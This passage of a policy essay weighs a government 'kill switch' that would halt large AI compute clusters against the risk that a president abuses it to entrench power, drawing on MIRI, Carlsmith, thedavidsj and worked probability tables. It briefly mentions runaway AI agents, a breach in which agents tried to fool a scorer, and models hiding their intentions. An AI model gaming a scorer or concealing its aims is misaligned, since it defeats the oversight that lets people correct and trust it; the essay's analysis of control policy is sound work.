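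Stopping every developer is also expensive. Suppose five developers each sell $129 million of AI services a day. A one-day halt interrupts $129 million of sales if it affects one developer and $645 million if it affects all five. If only one alarm in five is real, halting one developer is worthwhile if it prevents at least $645 million of damage in a real emergency. Halting all five has to prevent about $3.2 billion, even before counting the harm to customers.

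Officials would therefore be reluctant to use an all-or-nothing switch against one company's runaway agents. Slowing every large cluster to half speed would be less disruptive, but the agents would also keep working at half speed. The design is much better suited to Buterin's purpose, which is a long pause when the danger comes from the whole field.

Even with an all-or-nothing switch, a government would still want a selective one for an emergency at a single company. An official who wanted to punish a critic would use the selective switch, so the all-or-nothing design would prevent favouritism only during a general pause. The selective switch would still need a judge whom the president can't dismiss.

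## Could the control be more dangerous than the AI it is meant to stop?

Safeguards make a kill switch harder to abuse, but a determined president could still get around most of them. A legislature has to decide whether the remaining danger of abuse is smaller than the danger from an AI system that nobody can stop. Some people who take the threat of an AI catastrophe seriously oppose strict control of compute because they think it could cause a different kind of catastrophe.

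### The "draconian measures" argument

People who want to slow AI down often say the choice is between a large risk of catastrophe and a short wait for the benefits. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, the blogger thedavidsj argues that this leaves out the risk from government enforcement of the slowdown.

The essay argues that strict control of the world's compute would give its holder great power, because the controls would have to be severe and because so much depends on computing. Democracy is declining in many countries, which makes it more likely that somebody will abuse this power. A leader who captured it might be able to rule permanently. Permanent authoritarian rule could involve so much suffering and so little freedom that it would be worse than having no future at all. The essay concludes that the controls are probably more dangerous than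 the AI they would stop, but accepts some export controls and some checks on who buys computing power.

Some types of control give their holder more power than others. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, by Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, points out that a national regulator can permit or halt companies' work without running any AI itself, just as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building them. The comparison is fair for ordinary licensing but weaker for political abuse, because grounding a plane does little to a president's critics. Carlsmith is more worried about international controls, because rival countries have no neutral body they would trust with their AI secrets. Control might therefore go to a single joint project or one dominant country.

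The essay by thedavidsj, who reports having played a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls, also rejects the popular comparison of AI chips to uranium. Large quantities of uranium have two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can monitor the uranium without monitoring the people who use the electricity. AI chips have countless legitimate uses, so an authority looking for dangerous uses would have to monitor what everyone was doing. After months of searching for a technical way around this, thedavidsj concluded that there probably isn't one. Petrie and colleagues are more hopeful about their guarantee processors, but those are years away.

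An official can stop one cluster that is running a runaway model without watching everybody. Watching everybody becomes a problem when a government has to make sure that nobody anywhere is training a dangerous model, and the problem gets worse the longer a ban lasts. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would need about four and a half. The "draconian measures" argument is therefore strong against a worldwide ban lasting decades and much weaker against a power to halt a few very large clusters for a few days.

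### MIRI's comparison of four responses

Barnett and Scher reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They compare four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and rate each on four dangers. One of these dangers is "lock-in," in which the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Response | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
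| Off switch, then a worldwide halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US government races to build superintelligence first | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, much as today | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The off switch does best overall. Its worst rating is for lock-in, or permanent authoritarian rule, where it only matches light regulation. If these ratings are right, building the switch would greatly reduce the other dangers without making lock-in much more likely.

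These ratings are the researchers' own judgments, and a three-point scale can hide large differences. Lock-in risks of 6 per cent and 25 per cent might both count as medium. The low rating for loss of control comes mainly from the halt, which could last for decades. If officials used the switch only for short halts in emergencies, it would provide only part of that protection.

The comparison also assumes that many countries share the switch. Barnett and Scher admit that people could abuse the switch for authoritarian ends, but they think careful design and joint enforcement can reduce the risk. MIRI adds that lock-in is a more serious danger if one country gains a decisive advantage before the halt. By the same reasoning, a switch held by one American cabinet secretary should rate worse for lock-in than the shared switch in the table, at least if the secretary could use it to leave the government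 with the only advanced AI.

### Putting the trade-off into numbers

A simple inequality shows what the two sides disagree about. If the two catastrophes are equally bad, a switch is worth having when:

chance of a stoppable emergency × effectiveness of the switch > chance of an abusive executive × extra chance of entrenchment

An emergency here means a catastrophe that stopping large clusters could prevent. Effectiveness is how much the switch raises the chance of preventing it, compared with relying on companies and existing laws. Entrenchment means that the executive takes power permanently, and only the risk added by the switch counts.

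Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of such an emergency in the next ten years, and the switch raises the chance of preventing a catastrophe by 30 percentage points. The benefit is 1% × 30%, or 0.3 per cent. Suppose also that there is a 10 per cent chance of an abusive executive, and the switch raises that executive's chance of entrenchment by 2 percentage points. The harm is 10% × 2%, or 0.2 per cent, so the switch is worth having. If it raises the chance of entrenchment by 5 points instead, the harm is 0.5 per cent and the switch is not worth having. The benefit and the harm are equal at 3 points.

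| Assumption | Catastrophe prevented | Entrenchment caused | Worth having? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting figures | 1% × 30% = 0.3% | 10% × 2% = 0.2% | Yes |
| Switch is more useful to an abuser | 1% × 30% = 0.3% | 10% × 5% = 0.5% | No |
| Abusive executive is more likely | 1% × 30% = 0.3% | 30% × 2% = 0.6% | No |
| Emergency is more likely | 10% × 30% = 3% | 10% × 5% = 0.5% | Yes |
| Safeguards slow the switch but limit abuse | 1% × 25% = 0.25% | 10% × 1% = 0.1% | Yes |

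Much of the disagreement is about how likely an emergency is. Somebody who shares MIRI's view that human extinction is the default outcome might put the chance of a stoppable emergency at 20 per cent, which makes the benefit 6 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance of an abusive executive, the switch would be a bad idea only if it raised the chance of entrenchment by more than 60 points. Somebody who puts the chance of an emergency at 0.1 per cent would reject the switch if it raised the chance of entrenchment by half a point. Sastry and colleagues reason similarly, without numbers, suggesting that remote shutdown controls in chips may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

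The two catastrophes may not be equally bad. If permanent authoritarian rule is half as bad as the AI catastrophe, the switch is worth having as long as it raises the chance of such rule by less than 6 percentage points, rather than 3. If it is twice as bad, the limit falls to 1.5 points.

The two sides of the inequality aren't fully independent either, because an abusive executive might refuse to stop a favoured company's dangerous model. If the switch is useless under such an executive, the benefit in the starting example falls from 0.3 to 0.27 per cent. The inequality also leaves out smaller emergencies that the switch might stop and smaller harms, such as false alarms or a newspaper losing its AI tools before an election.

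### Which of the numbers have any evidence behind them?

The chance of an abusive executive has the most evidence. The V-Dem Institute, a research group at the University of Gothenburg that measures democracy around the world, found that nearly a quarter of countries were becoming less democratic in 2025. According to Democracy Without Borders, these 44 countries held 41 per cent of the world's population, while 18 countries were becoming more democratic. The United States and the United Kingdom were among ten countries that V-Dem newly classed as declining.

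*Losing Liberal Democracy* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) quotes V-Dem's report as calling the speed of the American decline "unprecedented in modern history", and adds that the executive has severely weakened checks and balances. This suggests that 10 per cent may be too low for the United States. But a fall in V-Dem's scores, which rest partly on experts' judgments, doesn't mean that a country's leader would use a kill switch to stay in power. American courts also ruled against the government in 2026 over Anthropic and the tariffs.

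The evidence that a kill switch would work is indirect. Engineers can stop a large cluster, but neither company recognised the source of the July attack in time, and no government has tried to stop a runaway AI system. If the estimate is 30 per cent, the true figure could easily be 5 or 60.

There is no record from which to estimate how often a catastrophic emergency would happen. The July breach doesn't show how likely AI agents are to do something thousands of times worse.

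The extra chance of entrenchment is the estimate with the least evidence, but raising it from 2 to 5 percentage points is enough to reverse the answer. Emergency powers often outlast the emergency, but that doesn't make a leader impossible to remove. Egypt's internet shutdown didn't keep Hosni Mubarak in power. No leader has yet tried to rule with the only advanced AI in the country, so there is no precedent to show whether that would be enough to prevent removal.

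### Could authoritarian rule become permanent?

Dictatorships have so far ended because the leader died, the army changed sides or too many people stopped obeying. AI systems that replaced soldiers and officials could remove some of these weaknesses. Doubt that AI will become that capable is a reason to worry less about both permanent dictatorship and AI escaping human control.

Nora Belrose argues in *AI pause will likely backfire* that even a successful worldwide pause would do more harm than good, because enforcing it would raise the risk of a permanent global tyranny. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett (not MIRI's Peter Barnett) expects that a pause of more than a few decades would probably need a global police state. Training human-level AI might eventually take about 10²⁴ operations, which he estimated cost roughly $1 million in 2023. A government would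 then have to stop anyone with that much money from training it, and stop researchers from publishing better algorithms.

Matthew Barnett would still prefer a police state to an AI catastrophe if the catastrophe were clearly imminent. He opposed a long pause because he thought the arguments that AI would cause such a catastrophe were too abstract, and he cited GPT-4's apparent grasp of human morality as evidence against them. The Hugging Face breach has weakened that part of his case, although the agents involved were trying to fool a scorer, not to take over the world.

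Carlsmith thinks some people in AI safety dismiss permanent authoritarianism too easily, either because they consider extinction incomparably worse or because they doubt anyone could control a superintelligent system. He also warns that if democratic countries slow down and authoritarian ones don't, an authoritarian country could gain a permanent military and economic advantage. Using a kill switch for several years could decide which country gains that advantage, though using it for a few days would hardly matter.

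### What would happen without a switch?

Even if governments reject a kill switch, someone could still gain too much power. Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* warns that power may concentrate among the companies that develop models, supply chips and own data centres. Voters can't remove a chief executive, and a company with a large enough lead might become more powerful than the government meant to regulate it. Carlsmith also expects unrestrained development to concentrate power in both companies and governments. He thinks a slowdown could give people time to adapt their checks and balances to AI.

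A kill switch gives the government some protection against a company that has become too powerful, but it doesn't protect anyone if the government and the company work together.

A government without a switch might also improvise one in a panic, much as the Commerce Department did against Anthropic in June 2026. After a serious attack, a president might use export law, the Defense Production Act and emergency powers together, then leave the courts to decide months later whether any of it was legal.

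A formal switch adds less danger than it first appears to, because an abusive executive could improvise with powers it already has. If it had a 10 per cent chance of entrenching itself with existing powers and a 12 per cent chance with a kill switch as well, the switch would add only 2 percentage points of risk. A law that also stopped officials from using vaguer powers to shut down AI could even lower the chance below 10 per cent. Supporters must count the switch's benefits in the same way. If companies would prevent half of the emergencies by themselves and a switch would raise that to 80 per cent, supporters can credit the switch with only the extra 30 points.

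### Now, later or never?

MIRI wants governments to start building an off switch now. It argues that controlling compute would become much less promising if the chip supply chain expanded first. Carlsmith supports "building the brakes" in case stronger evidence shows that people need them.

Waiting has one clear advantage if the present government is unusually dangerous. thedavidsj thinks that creating strict controls during rapid democratic decline is especially risky, since officials would be building the system when someone is most likely to capture it. But a legislature could pass a law now and delay its start. If Congress passed a law in 2027 to take effect in January 2029, neither party would know which president would hold the power first, so both would have a reason to limit it. The drawback is that the government would have no switch for two years.

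A legislature that waits for a disaster would probably write a worse law. Fear could push lawmakers to grant broad powers, as Congress did after Pearl Harbor, and they would have little time to debate whether judges should review those powers or when they should expire.

Governments could also build the safer parts first. A register of large clusters, a tested shutdown procedure at each company and a judge on call would give a president little new power, while a remote control in every chip would give much more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which contains the text of MIRI's draft treaty, also proposes to reach the full agreement in stages. Critics could fairly object that each stage makes the next one easier, since a government that knows where all the clusters are is closer to controlling them.

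People who oppose any kill switch need to answer a question from *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*: if audits and transparency reveal that an AI system is too dangerous, "what then?" *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, argues that a freeze collapses as soon as one country suspects another of cheating, and favors restraints that benefit each country whatever the others do, such as human control over lethal force. Such restraints may well last longer than a freeze, but they wouldn't stop a model that had already escaped from its developer.

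The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has tried to design a slowdown that doesn't concentrate power. Its plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, make AI companies more open and spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a verified agreement between the United States and China, followed by a cautious decade in which the arrangement stays reversible. These goals address much of the "draconian measures" argument. But the two governments would still have to enforce the agreement, and each would have to give up some of the control it gained by doing so.

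### Can a government give the power back?

A temporary ban on a technology can outlast its planned end. Matthew Barnett contrasts the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research, which scientists soon lifted, with Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power. The German government intended the moratorium to last three months, but it became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant in the country. In 2023, Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay advanced AI by more than ten years.

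Carlsmith expects an AI pause to continue by default if companies have to prove that their systems are safe, because nobody knows how to prove that a model isn't hiding its intentions. He therefore warns against demanding near-certainty before a pause ends. He assumes a 0.1 per cent risk each year of some other catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, that safe superintelligence could prevent. On that assumption, another year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from uncontrolled AI by more than 0.1 percentage points. He thinks each year of delay would easily do that for at least a few years.

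Carlsmith's calculation leaves out political risk. Suppose each year of a halt also adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk of permanent authoritarian rule, and that this outcome would be as bad as an AI catastrophe. The halt is then worth continuing only if it lowers the AI risk by more than 0.3 points a year. Safety research might achieve that in the first year but not in the tenth, when researchers have already solved the easier problems. Once the yearly reduction is too small, the halt should end even if some danger from AI remains.

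After a halt ends, the government still has the power to order another. Congress can vote to repeal that power, but the president can veto the repeal. An expiry date in the original law avoids this problem, because the power lapses unless Congress votes to renew it. Even a switch that is worth having at first may need an expiry date. Suppose nearly all of the 0.3 per cent benefit comes in the first ten years, while the 0.2 per cent risk of entrenchment recurs every decade. After 15 years the total risk equals the total benefit, and a switch kept longer than that does more harm than good overall.

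Repealing a kill-switch law wouldn't remove the controls already built into chips. If companies replace their chips every five years, many of the old controls would still be in data centres for years after the repeal. The government could publicly destroy its keys to those controls, but nobody could be sure that it hadn't kept a copy.
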